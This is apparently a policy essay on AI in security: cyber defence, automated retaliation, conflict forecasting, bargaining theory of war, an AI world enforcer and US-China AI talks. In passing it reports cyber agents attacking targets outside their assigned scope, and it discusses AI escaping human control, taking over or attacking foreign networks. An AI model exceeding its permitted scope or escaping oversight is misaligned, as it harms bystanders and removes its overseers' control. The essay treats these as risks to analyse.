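There is much less public evidence on how well AI detects cyber-attacks than on repair. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which is encouraging but only one case. When AISI engineers let AI agents look for weaknesses in the institute's own systems, one basic commercial alarm flagged none of the agents' activity. AISI also had a more advanced monitoring system, so this result covers only one simple product. AISI plans to test models against networks with active monitoring and people responding to incidents,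 which would provide better evidence.

An AI that detects an intruder can respond on the network it is defending, for example by disconnecting a machine or blocking a suspicious address. Speed matters here, because an automated attacker may finish while an analyst is still reading the alert. The harm from a mistake depends on the machine. A wrongly disconnected laptop is a nuisance, whereas a wrongly disconnected ventilator could kill someone. An owner can therefore reasonably let the AI act alone on some machines and require permission for others. (Cyber agents have sometimes attacked targets outside their assigned scope, which is another reason to limit what they can reach.)

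### Striking back

Retaliation requires *attribution*, or working out who carried out an attack. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, and they copy one another's tools. During the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malicious software disrupted the Games' computer systems. Parts of the code resembled the work of North Korean hackers, but researchers soon found that somebody had planted the resemblance. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A machine that retaliated within seconds based on the code might have hit the wrong country.

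Even a highly accurate AI could retaliate against the wrong party. If it identified the attacker correctly 95% of the time and retaliated 20 times, the chance of at least one strike on an innocent party would be 64%, assuming independent errors. Errors would be more likely when someone planted false clues to provoke a conflict between two other countries.

Even a correctly aimed strike can harm bystanders or escalate a conflict. The server that an AI disables may also store a hospital's records. A government that finds foreign code in its networks cannot easily tell whether the code is meant to stop a criminal, to spy or to prepare for war. If its own AI also retaliates automatically, the two systems could exchange several strikes before officials on either side know about the first. A patch avoids these risks because it changes only the defender's software.

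Striking back may be the quickest way to end some attacks. When criminals flood a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers, patching cannot stop them, but disabling the servers that direct the flood might. Police sometimes do this with a court's permission. But an AI's skill at repairing software is no evidence that it can identify an attacker or judge how a foreign government will react. Blocking the traffic at the defender's own network is less effective but much safer, because it doesn't require knowing who sent it.

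### Who is defended first

So far, AI companies have largely decided who gets the best defensive tools. Anthropic says it chose the first 50 or so Glasswing partners, then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which has to meet its security requirements. Local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers can apply to OpenAI for a share of $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) lists access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions.

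Software that billions of people use is a sensible place to start, and a repair to an open-source program helps everyone who installs it, including people in countries without an agreement. But no outside programme will scan software written specially for those countries' power grids or tax offices. Attackers who find the best-defended networks too difficult may target those countries instead.

The companies also accumulate dangerous knowledge. Anthropic has a list of nearly 33,000 possible software flaws that it has not reported to maintainers. Many may be trivial or mistaken, but anyone who stole the list would have a large collection of unrepaired weaknesses. A company could also raise its prices or cut off a customer, and its government could order it to cut off a whole country.

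OpenAI argues that these capabilities should not be concentrated in a few hands, and some evidence suggests that they need not be. The British pilot found that many models perform about equally well at scanning code if people divide the work sensibly. Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. The runner-up in DARPA's final chose not to use the most advanced models, and all seven teams agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use.

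Britain is planning a national "Cyber Shield" in which AI agents would defend critical infrastructure. GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, hopes to have it running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the agents would share warnings across the country and automatically block known malicious addresses. Each organisation would control the agents on its own network. If organisations could also switch to another company's model, no single supplier could leave the country undefended.

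## Whether a correct warning prevents anything

Repairing a software flaw protects people without anyone having to foresee an attack, but preventing a war or a massacre usually takes a warning. A warning saves lives only if somebody foresees the event, the people with the power to respond believe the warning and act on it, and their action works. A better forecaster directly improves only the first of these steps. In Ukraine, Israel and Rwanda, warnings turned out to be largely right, and disaster followed anyway, for different reasons each time.

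### Ukraine, 2022

In the autumn of 2021 American and British agencies saw tens of thousands of Russian troops gathering near Ukraine and intercepted military messages that made little sense unless an invasion was coming. *THE PHONE CALL* (Taipei Times, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, describes the warnings that followed. In November the CIA's director, William Burns, told Vladimir Putin what the Americans believed and the consequences he would face if he invaded. By January the Americans knew that Russian airborne troops planned to land at Hostomel airport, outside Kyiv, but they were less sure of the date. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) recounts that officials thought an attack likely on 20 January and then possible on 16 February, but the invasion began on 24 February.

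Putin decided whether to invade, and the warnings didn't stop him. Washington and London published secret intelligence to try to deter or delay him, though RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* questioned at the time whether the tactic was effective. President Volodymyr Zelensky decided how Ukraine would prepare. He feared that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy, and he suspected that Putin wanted this. Two days before the invasion, his security council rejected martial law, which would have let the army's commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, move his troops. The French and German intelligence agencies saw the same build-up but thought an invasion was too foolish for Putin to attempt.

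A perfect forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine would probably not have prevented it, but a better forecast of the fighting might have helped. According to The Intercept (2022), American intelligence reports predicted that Kyiv would fall within a week or two. When Ukraine's defence minister asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons in November 2021, officials turned him down. He compared himself to a neighbour with three days to live, whom people pity but don't give expensive medicine.

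Gustafson and colleagues still count the case as a success for intelligence, partly because the warnings gave Western governments time to equip and train Ukrainian forces. But even now the people involved disagree about what Zelensky should have done. Zaluzhnyi says he should have introduced martial law in January, or February at the latest. A Ukrainian military intelligence general told the investigation that a public alarm would have sent millions fleeing and that the country would most likely have fallen.

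### Israel, 7 October 2023

Hamas killed about 1,200 people in its attack from Gaza and took around 250 hostages. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Israel had learned of a Hamas plan to invade as early as 2018, but that its domestic security agency did not think the threat realistic. The army knew the plan as "Jericho Wall". IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email in which a sergeant in Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, told senior officers that Hamas had forces who had practised the plan and could carry it out when ordered. The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks into the war, according to JNS. More signs came in the night before the attack. A panel that reviewed the army's own investigations concluded that proper analysis could have produced a clear warning that night, i24NEWS reports, but the army took no meaningful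 steps.

A better forecaster might well have changed this outcome. Israel had troops nearby, officers with the authority to move them, and every reason to do so. Sending soldiers to the border overnight would have done little harm even if nobody had attacked. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) describes how the army had grossly underestimated what Hamas could do. An AI that did not make the same mistake might have taken the sergeant's evidence more seriously.

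An AI would still have had to identify the right night for an alert. If the army had gone on full alert every night from the end of 2018, it would have had more than 1,700 false alarms before the attack. The AI's warning would also have gone to the officers who had discounted the sergeant's.

### Rwanda, 1994

On 11 January 1994 General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, sent a cable to New York about an informant in the Interahamwe, a militia tied to the ruling party. The informant had been ordered to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital. He suspected this was for their extermination, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw the rest. Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours, starting with a hidden weapons cache.

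The UN's peacekeeping department refused to allow the raid. According to the 1999 UN inquiry, officials replied that it went beyond the mission's mandate and told Dallaire to take the matter to Rwanda's president. The genocide began in April and killed about 800,000 people in 100 days. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers at the start, and Belgium withdrew its contingent.

The cable looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Dobbs (2014) shows that the informant had exaggerated his own importance, and that his superiors suspected him of selling the militia's guns. Judges at the international tribunal for Rwanda were not convinced that the militia's weapons and training were intended for exterminating Tutsi, since the ruling party was also preparing for renewed civil war. Most of the killers used machetes and other simple weapons, so a raid on a store of rifles might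 not have stopped them.

More certainty might not have changed the UN's answer either. The Security Council had given Dallaire a weak mandate, and after the deaths of American soldiers in Somalia the United States would not take significant risks in Rwanda. The UN was also slow. After the killing started, the Council took more than a month to widen the mandate, and the troops and equipment took another three months to arrive, according to AFSA's *Predicting and Preventing Intrastate Violence*. At that pace, reinforcements requested on the day of Dallaire's cable would have reached Rwanda in mid-May at the earliest, five weeks after the genocide began.

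Researchers also disagree about what force could have achieved. Dallaire believed that with troops and the right mandate he could have prevented most of the killing, and Carnegie Corporation's *Preventing Genocide* (1998) argues that an early use of force might have succeeded. Kuperman, in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, calculates that an intervention ordered as soon as Western leaders knew of a nationwide genocide would have come too late to save more than a quarter of the 500,000 Tutsi who died. Des Forges had earlier disputed Kuperman's view of when those leaders knew, writing in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (2000) that American officials understood the killers' intentions within two days, not two weeks.

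If Kuperman is right about how long it takes to move an army, early warning becomes more valuable, because troops would have to set out before the killing began. But governments would then have to send soldiers into danger based on a forecast.

Outside governments had invested heavily in the Arusha peace talks before the Rwandan genocide. War on the Rocks' *Beyond 'Do Something'* argues that the useful question is what they could have done differently. An American diplomat writing for AFSA thinks the peace agreement itself helped set the conditions for genocide, because it formally stripped an entrenched regime of power while the regime still had its army.

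### Knowing what would stop a war

In mid-February 2022, several embassies evacuated staff from Kyiv. Departing diplomats are a strong indication that an invasion may be coming, but nobody would try to prevent one by ordering them to stay. The mistake of treating a sign of war as a cause is harder to spot when the sign is itself an attempt to keep the peace.

Imagine 200 disputed borders, half of them very tense and half mildly tense. Governments send mediators to 100 of them, mostly the very tense ones. These are the invented results:

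| Border | With mediators | Wars | Without mediators | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tense | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mildly tense | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Mediators reduce the risk of war on both dangerous borders and safer ones. Yet war is nearly twice as common where they go, because they go to the dangerous ones. A forecasting AI would therefore be right to raise its estimate of the risk of war when mediators arrive. But if the same AI advised governments and treated everything that predicts war as a cause of war, it would tell them to keep mediators away, and more people would die.

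An analyst can avoid the error by comparing only equally tense borders, provided that the data include a good measure of tension. But governments often use secret information to decide where to send mediators, and the data leave that information out. More computing power can't supply it. Choosing at random which borders get mediators would be far more reliable, but governments rarely do this.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

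Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Two lines show the difference from an ordinary forecast:

risk(*f*) = E[loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*

performative risk(*f*) = E[loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*(*f*)

*f* is the forecasting system, *x* is the information it receives, *y* is what happens, the loss is a penalty for error, and E means the average. In the first line, *D* is a world unaffected by the forecasts. In the second, *D*(*f*) is the world that results when people respond to them. Researchers can estimate *D* from historical data, but *D*(*f*) depends on how people will react to a system they have not used yet.

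A warning can hasten the violence it predicts. When Dallaire and the UN's envoy confronted Rwanda's ruling party with what they knew, the party's president reportedly ordered his people to distribute weapons faster. In November 2021, some NATO officials worried that a strong response to the American warnings would provoke the invasion.

Suppose two hostile countries both trust the same AI. If it forecasts a 90% chance of war, both mobilise, and war follows 90% of the time. If it forecasts a 10% chance, both stay calm, and war follows 10% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an average Brier score of 0.09, but the first leads to nine times as many wars. Training the AI purely for accuracy would give it no reason to prefer the forecast that leads to fewer wars.

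Perdomo and colleagues call a system performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the outcomes that its own predictions produce, so retraining would leave it unchanged. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable system can still be a bad one. In some settings, repeated retraining even leads to the system with the highest performative risk.

A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it, as when a warning brings reinforcements and the attacker gives up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how this can mislead later predictions in medicine. A model flags patients who are likely to return to hospital, doctors give them extra care, and fewer return. A model retrained on those results then underestimates the risk to future patients, who may not get the extra care. Similarly, a war-warning model could learn that military build-ups usually end peacefully,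 even though peace had depended on urgent diplomacy each time. Its risk estimates would fall, and governments might stop pursuing that diplomacy.

### One hundred warnings and twenty attacks

In April 2021, ten months before the invasion, the Americans had intelligence that Putin might use a speech on the 21st to make the case for military action in Ukraine. President Biden called him and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day Russia announced the end of its exercises on the border. Biden's offer may have prevented an attack, postponed one, or made no difference because Putin never meant to attack that spring.

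One case like this is a puzzle for historians. A long series of them makes it almost impossible to judge a security AI by its results. Suppose an AI gives 100 warnings of attack, a government acts on all of them, and 20 attacks take place. Each row of this table fits that record:

| Forecasts and action | Attacks coming | Prevented | Provoked by the action | False alarms | Attacks that happened |
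|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts, effective action | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Fair forecasts, fairly effective action | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Poor forecasts, useless action | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Worse forecasts, harmful action | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 20 |

If *q* is the share of warnings that would have come true without any action, and *e* is the share of those attacks that the action prevents, then:

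attacks that happen = 100 × *q* × (1 − *e*)

The record gives one number, 20, for two unknowns. The AI's supporters can claim that it prevented 80 attacks and its critics that it raised 80 false alarms, and another thousand warnings with the same results would not settle the argument. (In the last row *e* is negative, because acting doubled the number of attacks.)

### Ways to find out

Sealed forecasts would measure *q*. For a trial period, the AI records its warnings where no official can see them, and auditors open them afterwards. Suppose 40 of 100 sealed warnings come true, compared with the 20 attacks in the earlier record. If the world has not changed much between the two periods, this suggests that acting on warnings prevented about half of the attacks. The VIEWS forecasting challenge came close to this test. Hegre and colleagues liken its published forecasts to a pre-analysis plan,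 in which researchers commit to an analysis before they know the results. But anybody could read those forecasts and act on them. An agency that must keep its forecasts secret could publish a cryptographic hash of each one, as Anthropic does with the software flaws it finds, so that others can later check that the forecast was not changed.

The ethical objection is that the auditors in this example would hold 40 true warnings while people died. Sealing the forecasts is easiest to defend before anyone has reason to trust the AI, and while human analysts still give their usual warnings. The trial could also have a rule for opening any forecast of a catastrophe, though the auditors would then learn least about the most important warnings.

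With *staggered introduction*, a government gives the system to a few districts at a time, in random order, and compares them with districts that are still waiting. Every district gets it eventually, which makes the delay fairer. But attackers may move to a district without it, which would make the system look better than it is. The method also needs many cases. Suppose war breaks out in 2% of countries a year and the AI would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,600 country-years, half of them with the system, or 23 years of data from 200 countries. The method can't test whether the system prevents war between great powers, because there is only one world and so no comparison group.

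*Randomised low-risk interventions* are more practical. When there are too few mediators for all the places that the AI flags, assigning them by lottery is fair and lets researchers test whether they help. But no government could decide by lottery whether to defend a city. A government that randomised its secret operations would be unlikely to publish the results, and an enemy who learned which places the lottery had left unprotected would know where to strike.

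Sometimes the other side's papers show years later whether a threat was real. DW reports that Israeli investigators learned from documents found in Gaza and from questioning captured militants that Hamas had considered carrying out its plan in May 2021. If Israel had put extra troops on the border that month and nothing had happened, most people would have called it a false alarm.

### What early action achieves

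There is little evidence that acting on conflict warnings prevents violence. Hegre and colleagues write that governments and international bodies use forecasts to try to prevent escalation or, "more realistically", to soften its consequences.

The best experiments concern small conflicts. *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (Christopher Blattman, Alexandra Hartman and Robert Blair, 2014) reports a trial in 246 Liberian towns, 86 of which were chosen by lottery for training in how to settle disputes. A year later, the trained towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence, but they also had more extrajudicial punishment, which was unintended. The trial shows that outsiders can reduce local violence, but the towns were not responding to a forecast and no army was involved.

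Peacekeeping has been studied more, and Barbara Walter, Lise Morjé Howard and Page Fortna (2021) review the research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. They find that peacekeepers make violence less likely. Simple comparisons may understate this effect because peacekeepers, like the mediators in the example, tend to go to the harder cases. But peacekeepers usually arrive after a war has started or ended, so their success is weak evidence of what acting on a warning would achieve in a country still at peace.

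Claims that prevention saves money are based mostly on models. *Pathways for Peace* (2018), a joint study by the World Bank and the UN, estimated that prevention would save $5 billion to $70 billion a year. The range is wide because the calculation depends on assumptions about how often prevention succeeds, which nobody has measured well.

Acting on an AI's warnings could still save money even if most of them are wrong. Suppose 3% of the warnings are correct, acting on a correct one prevents war a tenth of the time, and a war costs $10 billion. Each response then saves $30 million on average, far more than it costs to send a team of mediators. This figure leaves out any harm the response might do. If responding also started a war in three of every 1,000 places where none was coming, it would cause about as many wars as it prevented.

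## Why wars start, and what an AI enforcer would change

A correct warning of war doesn't settle the dispute behind it. An AI with more authority might help two governments reach a deal, or force them to keep one. How much that would achieve depends on why governments fight when war usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would.

### A deal that both sides should prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys lives and wealth, and both sides would do better to accept a settlement that reflects the war's likely result. They cannot know that result in advance, but even a rough idea of the odds leaves room for a deal.

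Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 0.1 on the same scale. On average the first state would get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and the second 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives the first state between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If *p* is the first state's chance of victory and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' costs, the range is:

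*p* − *c*₁ < first state's share < *p* + *c*₂

The costs are relative to the stakes, so a cost of 0.1 could mean a small war over a minor province or a terrible one over something enormously important.

The calculation assumes that each state acts like one rational person who does not enjoy gambling with territory. Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while their citizens suffer for it, although he thinks they matter a great deal. Such a leader may, on balance, benefit from the fighting itself, and the range can vanish. Fearon wanted to know why even rational states sometimes fight, and he found three possible reasons: they keep secrets, dispute things that are hard to divide, and cannot trust each other's promises.

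### Secrets and bluffs

Each government knows things about its army and its willingness to fight that the other does not, so the two may disagree about who would win. Suppose each state expects losses from war equal to 0.1 of the value in dispute. If the first state puts its chance of victory at 0.6 and the second puts the first's chance at 0.3, the first will refuse any share below 0.5 and the second will concede no more than 0.4. No split is acceptable to both once the first state's estimate exceeds the second's by more than 0.2. Talking may not help, because each side gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is.

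Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, so they refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff gave his side about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had excellent intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, but the Russians would not have believed them if they had said so, and revealing their plan of attack would have ruined it.

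An AI forecaster that both sides trusted could reduce disagreements between analysts who interpret the same facts differently. To deal with secrets, it would have to learn them. In principle, it could do so as a mediator. Each government would confide in it, and it would propose a split without revealing what it had been told. If the only secret were how much each side minded the damage of war, the AI would not need to know it. It could propose 0.6, which is better than war for both sides as long as fighting does each of them some damage, though either might still refuse and hold out for more. If the secret were military strength, the right proposal would depend on what the governments told the AI, and both would have reason to exaggerate. The AI would then have to inspect their forces itself, and both governments would have to trust it not to pass on what it saw.

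Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that advanced AI could help in this way by providing information, monitoring arms control and reducing misperception. But they warn that AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, points out that satellites can find a data centre but cannot reveal which algorithms it runs. It adds that openness could make war more likely, since a country that learns how far its rival has progressed may become more inclined to attack.

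Better information has in the past made leaders more willing to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes how Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and concluded that it could not satisfy him. Powell also cites Fearon's finding that the two sides in a civil war usually understand each other's strength after a few years, yet many go on fighting. Even a perfect mediator would have had little hidden information left to reveal in those wars.

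### Prizes that are hard to share

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to split. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince should rule Spain. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because governments can compensate the loser with money or a concession elsewhere, or can draw lots. An AI mediator might be very good at finding such trades among hundreds of issues.

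Powell argues that fighting over indivisible prizes is really a problem of trust. Two evenly matched states should both prefer tossing a coin for the prize to fighting for it, since the coin gives them the same odds without the destruction. But the loser of the toss can still go to war, so neither state can trust the other to accept the result.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon compares states to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A sheriff could protect them both, but states have no sheriff. They therefore face a *commitment problem*, in which rivals cannot make binding promises about how they will behave later and so cannot rely on a deal that would benefit both.

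One form of the problem comes from surprise attacks. Suppose the first state would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if the second struck first. It then needs a share of at least 0.65 to make waiting worthwhile, but the second state will concede no more than 0.55, so no split removes both sides' temptation to attack. An AI inspector could help without using force. If it watched airfields and missile bases and immediately alerted the intended victim, an attacker would lose much of the advantage of surprise. Fearon doubts that fear of a surprise attack often causes a war by itself, but he thinks it makes other disputes harder to settle.

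Inspection is less useful when a concession would make one side permanently stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. An inspector could have caught Stalin secretly fortifying an island he had promised to leave unarmed, but would have been less useful against further demands, which Stalin could have made openly.

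### When a state expects to become weaker

The same reasoning can lead a state to attack a rival that is about to overtake it. In a two-period version of the first example, each period has a territory worth 1. The state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.1 chance next period, because its rival will be much stronger by then.

If it fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning the territory for both periods and pays the cost of war once:

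war now = 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

If it keeps the peace, the best it can hope for is that its rival gives it everything in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second, fighting would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the rival can demand the whole territory and expect it to give way:

best peace = 1 + 0 = 1.0

It therefore attacks, even if it expects never to be invaded, because, as Fearon stresses, it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

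A bargain that kept a 60:40 split in both periods would leave both states better off than war. The declining state would get 1.2 instead of 1.1, and its rival 0.8 instead of 0.7. But both know beforehand that the rival will be able to take everything once it is stronger.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Both states know the odds and value the two periods equally.
- A war now settles the dispute for both periods, and neither side minds risk.
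- The stronger rival makes the final demand and takes as much as it can.
- The shift in power is certain, and nobody can limit it or enforce a promise.

Changing just one number or assumption can make peace possible:

| Case | War now | Best peace | Can a deal prevent war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.1 | 1.0 | No |
| The state's later chance is 0.3, not 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| War costs each side 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes |
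| Only a 50% chance that the rival gets stronger | 1.1 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Somebody can enforce the 60:40 split | 1.1 | 1.2 | Yes |

Fearon's own model has no final period but similarly implies that a state attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power relative to the harm a war would do to it. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts of power underlie all the main kinds of commitment problem. A rival about to field a decisive AI could produce such a shift, perhaps faster than economic growth ever has.

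### Why an enforcer has to be stronger than everyone

The last row of the table gives the best theoretical argument for an AI enforcer. In the example, the stronger rival gains 0.6 in the second period by breaking its promise, because it takes the whole territory instead of 0.4. An enforcer would need the power to impose a loss greater than 0.6 on that state just when it had become the most powerful in the dispute. A coalition of other countries might manage this if it was still stronger than the offender and its members kept their promises to one another. An AI meant to do this for every dispute in the world would have to be stronger than any state or likely alliance.

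An enforcer solves the commitment problem only by concentrating power. If a great power could resist the enforcer, other states would again have little reason to trust that power's promises, so the enforcer would have to be stronger than any state. States would then have to rely on the enforcer's own promises, which nobody could enforce, and anyone who seized the enforcer would gain its power. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive superintelligence could replace the present disorder between states with a hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped human control might itself end up at the top.

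Some other remedies need less force. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength so that its rival has less reason to attack. European powers once did this by letting rivals make gains too when one of them acquired territory. A state today might share an advanced AI before it becomes decisive, and in the table a later chance of 0.3 is already enough to prevent an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests better lie detection, or an AI that would refuse to help its own country overpower others. Rivals would need proof that the refusal was genuine and that the owner could not retrain the AI once it had the advantage.

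Inspection can also solve the problem if it catches cheating early enough. If two countries agree not to build a decisive AI and one secretly starts, inspectors have to find the project before it is finished. The other country can then respond while it is still strong, and no world enforcer is needed.

### Threatening to sabotage a monopoly

The two-period calculation also applies to the enforcer. While one country is building an AI that could defeat every army, all the others are about to become much weaker. They have reason to stop the project even if they believe its builders want peace, because the builders cannot bind their successors.

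Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, try to make this danger a source of stability. They argue that a country racing for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails, since it might dominate them or lose control of the AI. Rivals can respond by sabotaging the project, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as bombing data centres. If every country expects this, none should attempt a monopoly. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments say clearly what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

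Sabotage appeals to a declining state because it could prevent the shift of power with far less harm than a war. But the threat deters only if it is likely to work and the rival believes that somebody would carry it out. Rendall and colleagues review several critics who doubt one or the other. It is unclear whether cyber-attacks could stop a well-protected project. Bombing would be more likely to work, but America and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over an apparently harmless computer program. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive attack less likely, much as the 50% chance does in the table, but it would also weaken deterrence.

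On the other hand, the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Greater transparency could therefore make the threat more believable and an attack more likely. Governments would also have to agree on which projects to sabotage, and an AI built to enforce world peace would be an obvious candidate.

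The decisive advantage might never arrive. Bostrom worries that AI could expose hidden missiles, as do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. But according to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If nuclear deterrence survives, no rival gains a decisive advantage, but the enforcer also could not safely coerce a nuclear power. Supporters of an AI enforcer therefore have to hope for the same breakthrough that would give rivals a reason to attack the enforcer.

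### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument against the view that America should race to build superintelligence first. The case for racing assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. The paper accepts both assumptions and argues that they make racing extremely dangerous. China would see the American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. Even if China did not attack, the hurried project might lose control of an AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower. If its builders kept control, they would have so much power at home that American democracy might not survive.

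They describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each country would rather hold back than race, provided that the other holds back too. Some invented scores show why trust matters. Suppose a country gives 4 to mutual restraint, 3 to racing alone, 2 to a race between both and 1 to holding back alone. If *q* is the chance that its rival holds back, then:

value of holding back = 4*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*)

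value of racing = 3*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*)

Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 0.5. If inspectors could raise each side's confidence above that level, they would prevent the race without an enforcer. If a government preferred racing alone to mutual restraint, its two top scores would change places, and it would face the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

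The argument is therefore weaker when a government wants to dominate. It also depends on inspectors being able to recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, but this is doubtful because the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to banks and hospitals, and use similar chips for both.

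### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have considered an international monopoly on a decisive technology before. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would send inspectors into every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of states that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

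The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed without Soviet consent, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

Both governments faced a commitment problem. The American timetable required the Soviets to open their country and stop their own programme while the Americans still had bombs and could find reasons to keep them. Under the Soviet timetable, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. Removing the veto was meant to make punishment credible, but the Soviets were usually outvoted at the UN and saw it as giving their rivals a legal right to punish them. Perhaps no terms would have worked, since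 Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

These objections would apply even to an impartial security AI. Governments would still have to decide who wrote its rules and who disarmed first, and the country that built it would have the advantage until the AI took over. Some Westerners, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the American nuclear monopoly lasted. The builders of an AI enforcer might be tempted to make a similar threat if a rival refused to join.

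### Where the talks stand in late 2026

America and China are discussing AI, but they aren't discussing anything like an international monopoly. Their negotiators talked about AI in September 2026 during trade consultations that China Daily describes as candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of what the White House calls "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

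On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out what he expected from the US and Chinese presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Such a channel could prevent an accidental war, for example if one country's AI escaped and attacked the other's networks. It would not limit what either government did with a decisive advantage. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

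The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can inspect a data centre or punish a government. States have discussed autonomous weapons separately since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional arms, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

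*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how much further a binding deal would have to go. To enforce its limits on AI training, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. America and China could each check the other's compliance independently, which avoids one of Moscow's objections to the Baruch Plan. The paper concedes that the agreement would give up America's technological lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

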